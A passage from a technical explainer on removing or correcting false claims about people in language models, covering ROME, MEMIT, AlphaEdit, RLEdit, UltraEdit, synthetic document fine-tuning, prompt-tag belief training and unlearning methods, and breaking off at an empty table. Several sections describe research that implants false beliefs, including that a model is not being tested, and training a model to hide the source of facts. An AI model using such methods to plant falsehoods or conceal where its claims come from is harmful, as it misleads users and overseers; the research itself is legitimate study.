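$$\Delta = \frac{(v^* - Wk^*)\,(C^{-1}k^*)^\top}{k^{*\top}C^{-1}k^*}$$

The layer currently returns $Wk^*$ for the subject, so $v^* - Wk^*$ is the gap between the current value and the wanted one. The matrix $C$ equals $KK^\top$, where the columns of $K$ are keys that the researchers collected by running the model on Wikipedia text, and $\top$ turns columns into rows. Multiplying by the inverse $C^{-1}$ reduces the change along directions that are common among other subjects' keys. The denominator is a number that scales the change so that the edited layer returns exactly $v^*$ for $k^*$. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula gives the one that least alters the values of the sampled keys, measured by total squared error.

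The change $\Delta$ is a rank-one matrix, meaning a column of numbers multiplied by a row. A LoRA adapter with $r = 1$ has the same form, but it comes from training, while ROME calculates $\Delta$ in one step once it has the key and the value.

### Reach against precision

A layer with only two numbers in each key and value is enough to show the main difficulty. Let $W$ and $C$ both be the identity matrix, which returns whatever goes into it, and let $k^* = (1,0)$ and $v^* = (0,1)$. The layer at present returns $(1,0)$ for this key, so the gap is $(-1,1)$, and the formula gives

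$$\Delta = \begin{pmatrix} -1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W + \Delta = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited layer now returns $(0,1)$ for $k^*$, as intended, but it uses the same table for every other key. Suppose a reworded question about the same subject produces the key $(0.8, 0.6)$. Multiplying this key by $\Delta$ gives $(-0.8, 0.8)$, which is 0.8 of the full change, so most of the correction carries over. An unrelated fact with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$ also receives 0.6 of the change, even though it should have stayed the same.

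The engineer can protect the unrelated fact by projection, which removes the part of the edit that points along the unrelated key. In this example, the row $(1, 0)$ in $\Delta$ becomes $(0.64, -0.48)$. Rescaling it so that $k^*$ still receives the full change gives $(1, -0.75)$. The unrelated fact's share is now $0.6 - 0.75 \times 0.8 = 0$. But the rewording's share also falls, to $0.8 - 0.75 \times 0.6 = 0.35$, because its key overlaps heavily with the unrelated key.

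ROME's matrix $C$ involves a milder form of the same tradeoff. If the sample used to compute $C$ contained nine more copies of the unrelated key, the unrelated fact's share would fall from 0.6 to about 0.09, but the rewording's share would also fall, from 0.8 to about 0.42.

Unrelated facts are easier to protect when keys have more dimensions. If the keys had three numbers, with the rewording at $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$ and the unrelated fact at $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$, the engineer could reduce the unrelated share to 0 and leave the rewording at 0.8. Real keys have thousands of numbers, so protecting an unrelated fact often weakens the edit's effect on rewordings less than in the small example. The effect should weaken most where two subjects have similar keys. ROME computes the key from a name, so two people with the same name could be very hard to separate.

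Meng and colleagues illustrate both properties with generated text. They edited GPT-2 XL to associate the physicist Pierre Curie with medicine. After a ROME edit, the model credited Curie with the first vaccine when given a differently worded prompt, and it still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy and astrophysics. After an edit with the older method MEND, the model described Millikan as working in medicine too.

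The model made up the detail about the vaccine to fit the new profession. Meng and colleagues caution that even after a successful edit, a model will guess plausible new facts that are probably false. Correcting one false statement could therefore lead the model to produce others. ROME's edits also work in only one direction. Changing what follows "The Space Needle is" does not change what follows "The iconic landmark in Seattle is", so the second prompt needs its own edit.

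### Many edits at once

ROME edits one fact at a time, but a company may have thousands of corrections to make. MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues described in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), inserts them together. It places the keys of all the new facts side by side in a matrix $K_1$ and computes

$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}$$

where each column of $R$ is the gap between the wanted and the present value for one fact. $C_0$ plays the part of ROME's $C$, multiplied by a number that sets how strongly to protect old knowledge. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains how the two methods differ: ROME insists that the layer return the new value exactly, while MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new facts and accepts a compromise. In the two-number example, with $C_0$ equal to the identity, even the edited key would receive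 only half of the change.

MEMIT also divides an edit between several layers, which tends to do less harm than making one big change to a single layer. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, it edits layers 3 to 8. The engineer first calculates the activation at layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. Layer 3 then supplies a sixth of the difference between the current activation and this target, layer 4 supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on, until layer 8 supplies the rest. Each change affects the layers above it, so the engineer recalculates the activations after each one.

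AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues presented in *AlphaEdit* (2024), projects the change away from knowledge the engineer wants to preserve, as in the example above. First the engineer runs the model on 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and collects their keys. A standard decomposition then finds the directions that these keys hardly use, and from them the engineer builds a matrix $P$, which removes everything else from the edit. The change is

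$$\Delta = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P + K_1K_1^\top P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, so that new corrections do not overwrite old ones. The identity matrix $I$ comes from a penalty on large changes, which the small example left out.

Fang and colleagues prove that this edit leaves the layer's output unchanged for the preserved keys. The proof requires directions that those keys do not use at all, but real keys nearly always use every direction a little. The method therefore treats a direction as unused if its score in the decomposition is at most 0.01, which makes the protection approximate. The protection also depends on how well 100,000 Wikipedia facts represent everything else the model has learned, including facts about people who have no Wikipedia page.

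Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, got nearly the same editing scores as Fang and colleagues on the three original models, although the protection of other knowledge weakened after several thousand edits. The method failed on two other models, Microsoft's Phi-3 and Google's Gemma 2. It probably failed on Gemma 2 because that model rescales the output of each small network before adding it to the activation, while AlphaEdit's calculation assumes that the output is added unchanged. An operator therefore cannot assume that a published editing method will work on its own model. Storing a correction in little-used directions to protect other knowledge may also make the correction less durable, since Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, found that later training removed AlphaEdit's edits more easily than MEMIT's.

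### Learned editors and the current methods

MEND, from 2021, uses a second neural network to produce edits instead of solving an equation for each fact. Given a question and the desired answer, ordinary fine-tuning computes a gradient, a table of how each weight should change to make that answer more likely. Applying the gradient directly tends to affect too much of the model's other behavior. MEND first passes it through the second network, which was trained on many practice edits to turn gradients into more precise changes.

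A gradient table is as large as the table of weights, so a network that processed it directly would be enormous. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models* how MEND avoids this. A layer's gradient can be written as a column multiplied by a row, $\delta u^\top$, where $u$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ measures how its output should change. The second network only converts $\delta$ and $u$ into improved versions, $\tilde\delta$ and $\tilde u$, and the edit is $\tilde\delta\tilde u^\top$. For a table with 4,096 rows and columns, the network processes 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

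MEND's second network learns to edit the original model, so it becomes less suited to the task as each edit changes that model slightly. Li and colleagues report that such editors tend to fail after about 100 successive edits. Their method, RLEdit, trains the second network on whole sequences of edits by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. After each practice edit, the reward is higher if the model gives the new answer, still gives the most recent earlier corrections, and keeps its answers to unrelated questions. The reward is lower if the edit changes the weights a lot. RLEdit remained usable after more than 20,000 edits, and each edit took 0.17 seconds.

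UltraEdit, by Gu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *UltraEdit*, needs neither a second network nor a marked subject in the question. For each correction, it runs the model once forwards to record the activation $h$ at the position of the answer, and once backwards to get the gradient. It rescales both using running averages over all corrections so far, because each round of edits shifts the typical size of these numbers. Then it computes the change to the weights in a single step:

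$$\Delta\theta = (H^\top H + I)^{-1}H^\top V$$

The rows of $H$ are the activations, and the rows of $V$ are the rescaled gradients, with a minus sign and a factor for the strength of each edit. Like MEMIT, the method balances fitting the new answers against keeping the change small. Gu and colleagues applied up to 2 million edits this way, and they can edit a model with 7 billion weights on a consumer graphics card. The computation required is therefore a weak reason to refuse to correct a single fact.

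Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, chose AlphaEdit, RLEdit and UltraEdit to represent current editing practice. In their tests on a Llama model with 8 billion weights, AlphaEdit produced the new answer most often and UltraEdit changed unrelated answers least, but they doubt that the edits change more than the wording of answers. Progress since then has been incremental. *FisherEdit* (October 2026) protects old knowledge according to Fisher information, a measure of how strongly a model's output depends on each weight, and its average scores on a standard test are 1.1 to 2.4 points higher than AlphaEdit's. *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (November 2026) proposes sparse targets for edits and still uses AlphaEdit and RLEdit for comparison. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that all the methods it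 tested get worse over a long enough series of edits.

Some other editing methods store corrections in a separate memory and use them when a question seems to match. They do less damage to the model because they don't change its original weights. But like an output filter, they leave the falsehood in the model, which is a defect if the goal is to remove it.

### Whether tracing shows where to edit

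ROME and MEMIT edit layers chosen by causal tracing, which is meant to locate where a model stores a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, found that tracing is not a reliable guide to where a fact should be edited. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly and edited each one with ROME at various layers. Edits at the layers ROME and MEMIT use worked even for the many facts that seemed to be stored elsewhere. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, edits were if anything slightly less successful for facts with a strong trace at that layer (a correlation of −0.13). At most other layers, trace strength had almost no relationship to edit success.

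The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. So some layers are better for editing in general, but tracing an individual fact gives almost no further help in choosing one.

Meng and colleagues had found that edits work best in roughly the layers that tracing identifies, but they averaged over many facts, which can hide the lack of a relationship for individual facts. Hase and colleagues also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Even in the most favourable case, which used the same noise as tracing, the traces explained only about 3% more of the variation. Their experiments covered short English prompts and models of up to 6 billion weights, so larger models could in principle behave differently.

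Later work has supported them. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, cite follow-up studies with similar results and report experiments on three models, the largest with 12 billion weights. They found that editing one fixed layer per model and test set usually works almost as well as editing the best layer for each fact. On biographical text in GPT-2 XL, accuracy was 0.89 with the best layer for each fact, 0.83 with the best fixed layer, and 0.69 with the layer chosen by causal tracing. They propose finding the fixed layer with gradients instead of causal tracing.

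An engineer can therefore correct a birth date without knowing where the model stores it, so a successful edit does not prove that the old date is gone. Each layer adds information to a running total, and Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit at one layer can override what several others contribute. If so, the old date may still be in those other layers. The model would then have reached the second grade of removal, stating the truth, but it would be unclear whether it had reached the fourth.

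### When there is no replacement

All these editing methods require the engineer to supply a new answer. ROME finds $v^*$ by making $o^*$ more likely, so it can't find $v^*$ without $o^*$. MEMIT defines every request as a triple that includes an object. RLEdit and UltraEdit begin with the gradient for a desired answer.

A wrong birth date meets this requirement, because Schrems can prove when he was born and the engineer can enter that date as the new object. The ROME formula does not include the old object, so in principle it can install the right date even in a model that gives a different wrong date each time, as DeepSeek-V3 does with Kalai's birthday. This possibility of correcting confabulated facts is an important point in favour of editing.

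The murder story about the man in Norway has no such replacement, because there was no crime. An engineer could still try entering "nothing" as the object after "was convicted of", but this would correct only one kind of sentence. The story made several other claims, each with its own relation, and the model could still repeat those after the edit.

The engineer could instead supply a true answer to the man's question about who he is. OpenAI would then have to collect facts about a private person and write them into a model that strangers use, and he might well object to that more than to the model saying nothing about him. The format is also a problem, because MEMIT does not allow two requests with the same subject and relation but different objects. This restriction doesn't affect a fact with a single value, such as his date of birth, but it rules out separate requests naming each of his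 three sons.

Another possibility is to lower the probability of the false answer without supplying a replacement. Hase and colleagues called this fact erasure and tested it by minimising the probability of the original answer. But the probabilities of all possible next tokens must add up to one, so lowering one raises others. Suppose that after "He was convicted of" a model gives "murder" 60%, "fraud" 20% and "assault" 20%. If an engineer reduces "murder" to zero and the others keep their proportions, "fraud" and "assault" rise to 50% each, and the completed sentence still describes the man as a criminal.

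The most promising replacement for a false belief is an admission of ignorance, such as "I have no information about this person". Editing methods can in principle use such a statement as their target, since they can take any text. The usual tests are little help in judging how well this would work, because every edit in them has a definite new answer. CounterFact, the test set that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, has 21,919 records, and each one replaces a true object with a false one. Causal tracing doesn't help either, since it starts from an answer the model reliably gives. Hase and colleagues left out facts that GPT-J got wrong so that there would be some knowledge to locate.

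In *KnowledgeSmith*, Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe editing and unlearning as the same calculation with different targets. Editing moves the model towards a corrected answer, while unlearning moves it towards a neutral one, as if the end of the sentence were blank. On this view, the false claim about the man in Norway needs unlearning. Yet even in their unlearning experiments, they redirected the model to a rewritten fact because, they argued, real cases usually involve updating knowledge rather than erasing it. That reasoning fits birth dates, but with an invented crime there is no updated fact to redirect the model to.

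## Retraining and fine-tuning on corrected text

Knowledge editing calculates a change to a model's weights. Engineers can instead change the text that the model learns from. They can retrain it from scratch on a corrected dataset, which the CNIL considers the most effective remedy, or fine-tune the existing model. Fine-tuning takes far less compute, and researchers have become good at using it to instill beliefs in models, though the beliefs they instill are nearly always false.

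### Starting again from a corrected dataset

Suppose a newspaper once confused a man with a convicted namesake, and the article went into a model's training set. To correct the article and retrain the model, engineers first have to find it. A search for the man's name also returns passages about other people who share it, and misses passages that only call him "the accused". The CNIL suggests, but does not require, that a developer who has scraped the web keep an index of page addresses and ask people which pages concern them. A company that cannot identify people in its training data does not have to keep the data just so that it can retrain later, but without the data it cannot retrain the model on corrected text.

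Finding one article may not be enough, because errors get copied. In *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, Gracia (2026) searched training data for mistakes in EU laws that the EU had formally corrected. In a public dataset for training legal models, 1,989 of the 2,082 mistakes he could check were still there. He also searched French and Italian web pages in another training dataset and found copies of at least 124 corrected mistakes, 113 of them on sites not run by the EU. An AI model did nearly all the reading for this study, so the exact counts are somewhat uncertain. But if the EU's corrections don't reach the people who copied its laws, a private person's letter to a newspaper is unlikely to be more effective at getting copies of an article corrected.

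The engineers can delete or rewrite the passages they find. If they rewrite some copies and miss others, the new model will learn from both versions and may not be able to tell which is right. When Gracia showed five models an erroneous passage beside the corrected one, they chose the corrected one 53% of the time, little better than chance. When he added dates and marked one passage as the correction, the four larger models chose the correction at least 99% of the time. This suggests that rewritten passages should be labeled as corrections. However, he put the labels in the prompt and did not test whether they would help in training data.

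The company then begins pretraining again from random weights. It has to repeat the later fine-tuning too, because that adjusted the old weights. After releasing the new version, it has to get rid of the old one. The CNIL wants companies to encourage customers to delete earlier versions, and recommends publishing updates to datasets so that people can follow the progress of their requests.

If the engineers found every copy, the article had no influence on the new weights, an assurance that editing cannot give.

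### Falsehoods with no source

Legal remedies "assume a record that can be corrected", as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, but a confabulation has no such record.

*HALoGEN* (2025) tried to trace models' false statements to large collections of web text, used in place of training data that was undisclosed for most of the models. Of 29 non-existent software packages that Llama 3 70B had recommended, 21 appeared somewhere in the text. But when models described meetings between historical figures whose lives never overlapped, the two names rarely occurred in the same document. Models also named the wrong universities for American senators, even though the text used for the Llama models commonly contained the right ones. Correct information in the training data therefore does not guarantee a correct answer.

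Retraining may replace one confabulation with another. Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation and got three different wrong answers, although their developers probably trained them on much of the same web text.

Later stages of training can also add falsehoods. Many developers now train models to reason at length before answering, using reinforcement learning that rewards a correct final answer. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, point out that this reward reinforces everything the model wrote before the answer, including false statements. They trained six open models on trivia and on questions about stories, collected false statements from reasoning that had ended in a correct answer, and turned them into multiple-choice questions. Later versions of the models chose these falsehoods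 an average of 4.83 percentage points more often. For falsehoods about questions the models had not trained on, the increase was 0.17 points.

It made almost no difference whether the model later retracted the false statement. The effect on any one claim is small, and choosing a falsehood from a list is different from stating it unprompted. But 25 to 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained false statements. A company could therefore remove every error from its dataset and still train new ones into the model.

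### What retraining costs

*The price of the frontier* (Poleg) charts the estimated cost of the most expensive training run to date. By July 2026 it had reached hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the figure for GPT-4 in 2023. The estimates, from the research group Epoch AI, include energy and a share of the hardware's price.

Developing a model costs much more than its final training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went on the final runs for the models it released. The rest went on experiments, synthetic data and other research. A company that retrains a model on corrected data already has a working procedure, so it could repeat just the final run. Even that could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, which would be hard to justify for correcting one birth date.

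But the large developers keep training new models anyway. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If a correction waits for the next training run, the extra work is mostly finding and changing the passages. There could be many corrections to make. Google receives about 47,000 requests a month to remove links from its search results, 84% of them from private individuals, according to *What Should LLMs Forget?* (2025). If chatbots attracted a tenth as many requests, their developers would receive about 4,700 a month.

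The main problem for the person making the request is then the delay, because the GDPR allows three months at most and the next model trained from scratch may take longer.

### Documents from a world where the claim is true

Fine-tuning an existing model takes much less time than retraining from scratch. The simplest approach is to train it on the corrected sentence, perhaps in several wordings. Synthetic document fine-tuning instead uses thousands of machine-written documents that all treat the new claim as true. Slocum and colleagues used it to train various falsehoods into Llama 3.3 70B, such as the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F).

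1. They write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. This account includes background, supporting reasons and consequences, such as what the high temperature does to the crust.
2. A language model lists types of document that might exist in that world, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It then proposes specific ideas for each type and writes the documents, which are about 500 tokens long.
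3. The language model criticises and revises each document. One round of revision strengthened the resulting belief, but a second brought no further gain.
4. The researchers put a short marker at the start of each document and mix 40,000 of these documents with 40,000 ordinary web pages.
5. They train a low-rank adapter on the mixture, with $r = 64$.

The training uses the same objective as pretraining. For each document, the engineer computes

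$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. The factor $m_t$ is 0 for the marker, so that the model does not learn to write it, and 1 for everything else. If the model gives "450" a probability of 0.01 in a recipe, that token adds 4.6 to the total. At a probability of 0.5 it adds only 0.7. Training adjusts the adapter to lower the total. The model gets no separate signal that the claim is true. It just gets better at predicting documents whose authors take the claim for granted.

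Without the marker and the web pages, the model tended to mention the implanted fact in answers to unrelated questions. In the case of the man in Norway, it would be a serious fault if the model denied the false claim about him without being asked.

However, training a model not to bring up a claim where it is irrelevant can also stop the model from using it where it is relevant. *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning* (Højmark and Scheurer, 2026) describes how Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, adapted the procedure. Its models often answered direct questions with the implanted fact but did not act on it in practical tasks. To make the models use the fact more, the researchers left out the marker and, in some experiments, the web pages too. Engineers correcting a false belief would need to test both that the model uses the correction whenever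 it is relevant and that it does not bring it up elsewhere.

The documents are cheap to generate. Slocum and colleagues spent around $80 per claim on 40,000 documents (about 20 million tokens), or $16 with a smaller model. Belief usually began to appear with 2,000 to 10,000 documents, though the least plausible claims needed more. For plausible claims, the researchers could also use fewer documents and repeat them several times.

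They also varied the documents to find out which features mattered. Documents worked much better when they agreed with the original account and stated the claim directly, while realism mattered much less. Replacing well-known people and institutions with fictional ones, or removing them, made no clear difference. A document that cited a birth certificate would therefore probably be no more effective in training than one that cited no source. With this method, the model will learn a mistaken correction as readily as a true one.

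### Why paraphrases are not enough

Slocum and colleagues tested the value of variety in the training documents by keeping their number at 40,000 and changing how many different prompts were used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the original account. Models trained on these paraphrases did about as well as the others when asked directly about the claim, but much worse on questions that required applying it, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run.

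The likely reason is that paraphrases surround the claim with much the same text, so the model can predict them by linking a few phrases about cakes to "450". A recipe, a safety manual and a program for a smart oven use the same number in different contexts. To predict all of them, the model probably has to change something it uses in many contexts.

Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, found a similar advantage when teaching true facts. They took 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia and trained a Llama model with 8 billion weights on the relevant pages. The model itself proposed ways of studying each page, such as drawing up a timeline, linking a fact to related ones or making an analogy, and then wrote new texts using them. They compared this method with simpler kinds of training.

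| Training text | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 7% |
| The original pages, repeated | 16% |
| Paraphrases of the pages | 26% |
| Generated questions and answers | 48% |
| Texts from varied study methods | 66% |

Generating more paraphrases soon stopped helping, probably because there are only so many ways to reword a page. Variety also improved answers to direct questions in this study, which it hardly did for Slocum and colleagues. Slocum and colleagues' models had only one claim to learn, and 40,000 paraphrases may be enough to teach a model to repeat a single claim.

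The best score in the table equals the same model's score with the right page in its prompt, but the model still got a third of the questions wrong. Recall also fell substantially when Lin and colleagues added four or sixteen times as many other Wikipedia pages to the training data. They recovered it by making larger adjustments at each step and mixing in more ordinary pretraining text. A company that fine-tuned a model on thousands of corrections at once might face the same problem.

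Researchers have generated a trillion tokens from all of Wikipedia and trained a model on them. This suggests that a better way to correct confabulations through retraining is to add varied, true documents to the next training set. A public figure's birth date, for example, would then appear in many contexts instead of once or not at all.

### One model that accepts any claim in a tag

Ordinary synthetic document fine-tuning needs a new training run for each claim or set of claims. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to train one model to treat whatever they wrote inside a special prompt tag as something it already knew.

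The researchers had a language model invent about 10,000 false facts in 31 subject areas and write documents in which each one was true. In training, each document followed a tag containing its fact, and the loss counted only the tokens of the document. This taught the model being trained to continue as if the tagged fact were true. The researchers added some documents about true facts so that the tag would not become a sign of falsehood. They also added ordinary requests with no tag, an empty tag or a tag containing an irrelevant fact, to teach the model to ignore the tag when it didn't matter.

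They tested the model by filling the tag with facts it had never trained on. They counted an answer as showing belief if it relied on the fact without mentioning the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the original model gave such answers at a rate of 0.09. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000, with 100 documents for each fact. Each tenfold increase after the first 100 facts added about 0.1. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and the rates were lower on false facts from two public datasets.

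This would be a convenient way to handle corrections, since an operator could write the true birth date in the prompt's tag without retraining the model. But the method is closer to a standing instruction than to a change in what the model has learned about a person, because anyone who ran the model without that tag would get the old answer.

It also worked less well for events after the model's training data ended. The model had no earlier knowledge of them and tended to attribute the fact to the prompt. A private person who does not appear in its training data might cause the same difficulty.

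The researchers' aim also conflicts with rectification because they wanted the model to present the fact as its own knowledge, and in a further stage of training they penalised any mention of the tag. Someone correcting a record usually wants the source to be visible. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that every generated statement about a person be traceable to a source or marked as unsupported. Sutradhar and Roger themselves regard the method as a research tool, not something for models in public use.

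### Implanting a falsehood and restoring a truth

Researchers developed these methods mainly to study what happens when a model believes something untrue, for example that nobody is testing it. Slocum and colleagues based their main results on 24 false claims. They also implanted 20 true facts, but only to check that a probe was not just detecting traces of synthetic training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) uses nearly the same recipe with five claims, including a false result for a Kansas abortion vote, and measures success by "False Fact Alignment".

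Lin and colleagues taught truths, but about subjects with Wikipedia pages, and they did not select questions on which the model held a particular false belief. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, came closer to correcting false beliefs. They collected about 2,000 factual questions that each of three models answered wrongly, and tried to replace the wrong answers with the right ones. One type of fine-tuning, which had scored nearly 100% on older tests, corrected only around 60% of the errors in two of the models. The older tests had included many questions that the models already answered correctly. But Huang and colleagues did not test synthetic documents, and their facts came from Wikidata, a public database that covers few private individuals.

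Nobody seems to have published an experiment that uses synthetic documents to correct a model's false statement about an obscure private person. Existing results give some reason for optimism. Slocum and colleagues found that how probable a model considered each false claim before training explained around 60% of the variation in success on most of their measures. An ordinary fact about a private person should seem plausible to the model. If the old answer was a confabulation, there may also be little training text that contradicts the new one.

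A public figure's birth date looks like a good candidate for this method. Engineers could generate interviews, conference programmes and biographical notes that all imply the same date, and check the documents against a published biography. As with editing, people with the same name would complicate the correction.

The murder story is much harder to correct in this way. Stating the claim directly works best, so thousands of documents would have to repeat that the man in Norway has killed nobody. Varying the documents would also require details about his life, which the company would have to collect or let a language model invent. Language models handle such details poorly. Højmark and Scheurer found the name "Sarah Chen" 439,000 times in their synthetic data. Unless someone checked every document, the company would train its model on new inaccurate statements about the man, and perhaps about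 other real people.

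## Unlearning a false statement without replacing it

Unlearning requires only the statement that the model should stop making, so a company does not have to collect or invent details about a person's life. Researchers have often developed unlearning with the GDPR's right to erasure in mind, and their definition of success reflects that right.

### A model that never saw the data

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues define exact unlearning in *Machine Unlearning* (2019) by comparing two procedures. In one, a developer trains a model on a dataset $D$ together with one person's data $d_u$, and then unlearns $d_u$. In the other, the developer trains on $D$ alone. If $A$ stands for training and $U$ for unlearning, then unlearning is exact when

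$$\Pr[\,U(A(D \cup d_u),\, d_u) \in S\,] = \Pr[\,A(D) \in S\,]$$

for every set $S$ of possible weights. The definition uses probabilities because training is partly random. The order of the examples varies, so two runs on the same data produce different weights.

Retraining from scratch without $d_u$ meets this definition. Anything cheaper is difficult, because each update during training depends on all the earlier ones and nobody can efficiently calculate what one example contributed. Bourtoule and colleagues therefore reorganise the training in advance:

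1. They split the data into shards, with each example in only one shard, and train a separate model on each shard.
2. They divide each shard into slices and add these to the training one at a time, saving the weights before each new slice.
3. To answer a question, the models vote.
4. To unlearn an example, they go back to the weights saved before its slice came in, and retrain that one model from there.

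The removal is exact because the other models never saw the example. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the researchers handled eight removal requests on a simple dataset of purchases 4.63 times faster than by full retraining, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a large collection of images, they handled 39 requests only 1.36 times faster, and accuracy fell by 19.45 points. Starting from an already trained model reduced that loss to about two points.

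This scheme works poorly for large language models. Most of the saving disappears when there are many requests. On average, 60 random requests would affect 95% of 20 shards, and a popular chatbot could receive thousands a month. The company would also have to run 20 models to generate each token. Accuracy would probably fall most on facts about little-known people, because only one or two of the models would have been trained on text about any given person, and the others would outvote them with wrong answers. A developer must also plan for shards before training starts, because, as Bogen and colleagues point out, nobody can convert an existing model such as Llama 3 405B afterwards.

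### Training a claim out of an existing model

Nearly all unlearning of language models is therefore approximate. The developer fine-tunes the existing model using a forget set, which contains the text to unlearn, and usually a retain set of other text on which the model should behave as before. Training minimises

$$L = L_{\text{forget}} + \lambda L_{\text{retain}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the importance of preserving other behaviour. The main methods differ in how they define $L_{\text{forget}}$. In what follows, $x$ is a question about a person, $y$ is the false answer, $p$ is the probability that the model now gives to this answer, and $p_0$ is the probability it gave before unlearning.

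Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training:

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p(y \mid x)$$

Lowering this number makes the false answer less likely, but a logarithm has no lower limit. Reducing the probability from 0.0001 to 0.00001 lowers the loss as much as reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01, so training keeps changing the weights long after the model has stopped giving the answer.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, tested gradient ascent on TOFU, a benchmark in which researchers train a model on questions and answers about 200 fictitious authors and then try to make it forget some of those authors. When they removed two authors, forgetting was best after six training steps and then rapidly got worse. In a run that removed ten, the model ended up writing gibberish. Gradient ascent would stop a chatbot from calling the man in Norway a murderer, but it might also make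 the chatbot incoherent about everyone else.

Negative preference optimization, or NPO, slows the process down as the answer becomes rare:

$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

NPO takes each training step in the same direction as gradient ascent but multiplies it by $2p^\beta/(p^\beta + p_0^\beta)$, where $p$ is the false answer's current probability and $p_0$ is its probability before unlearning. With $\beta = 1$, this factor starts at 1 and falls to about 0.02 once the false answer is a hundred times less likely. As $\beta$ approaches zero, NPO approaches gradient ascent. On TOFU, NPO with a retain set was the only method tested that could convincingly remove what the model had learned about 20 authors and keep most of its other abilities.

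After NPO, the model answered questions about the forgotten authors fluently but incorrectly. Zhang and colleagues consider this a good result because their standard is a model that never read about those authors, which would also guess. If the authors were real people, each wrong guess would be a new false statement about them.

Representation misdirection, or RMU, disrupts the activations inside the model and ignores the answer. *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) gives its loss, which in simplified notation is

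$$L_{\text{RMU}} = \lVert h(x_f) - c\,u \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert h(x_r) - h_0(x_r) \rVert^2$$

Here $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $h_0$ is the same activation in the original model, and $x_f$ and $x_r$ are texts from the forget and retain sets. The direction $u$ is random but fixed, and $c$ scales it. Training pushes the activations for forget texts towards this meaningless direction and keeps those for retain texts close to their original values. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) explains that the developer chooses the layer by trial and error, and that training can also adjust earlier layers.

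RMU became known as a way to remove hazardous knowledge, such as how to make weapons, for which it matters little what the model writes instead. It looks like a poor fit for removing a single claim about a person. The model produces both the murder story and the true details about the man's family in response to his name, so disrupting what it computes from the name would probably disrupt both. It might also affect what the model writes about other people with the same name.

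The last approach trains the model to admit ignorance. The developer keeps the question, replaces the false answer with a new answer $\tilde y$ such as "I don't know", and uses the ordinary training loss:

$$L_{\text{IDK}} = -\log p(\tilde y \mid x)$$

A variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains on pairs of answers to make "I don't know" more likely relative to the old answer. (Zhang and colleagues obtained NPO by leaving out the preferred answer from DPO.) Both methods tend to overshoot, and the models in their tests began to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions.

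Even so, this is the only one of these methods that determines what the model will say afterwards. An admission of ignorance would be accurate about the man in Norway, but it would help Schrems much less, because he wants the right date. A developer could use that date as the preferred answer in DPO, but would then be replacing the falsehood, as in knowledge editing.

### What the model says afterwards

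Most tests of unlearning measure whether the model still gives the old answer. In *RESTOR*, Rezaei, Chandu and colleagues (2024) also checked whether it went back to giving the correct one. A Llama model with 8 billion weights initially got 66% of 1,051 facts about 50 famous people right. They then trained it on 3,000 passages containing false versions of these facts, mixed with true statements about other subjects. In one experiment, this lowered its accuracy to 46%. Finally, they applied three unlearning methods to the same passages, without showing the model any correct answers.

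The table covers the facts that the model knew before the false training and got wrong after it. NPO brought accuracy back to 63%. Gradient ascent reduced it further, to 35%. KL, a method that maximises the difference between the model's old and new predictions on the forget set, also reduced it further, to 42%.

| Method | Truth restored | New wrong answer | Same wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
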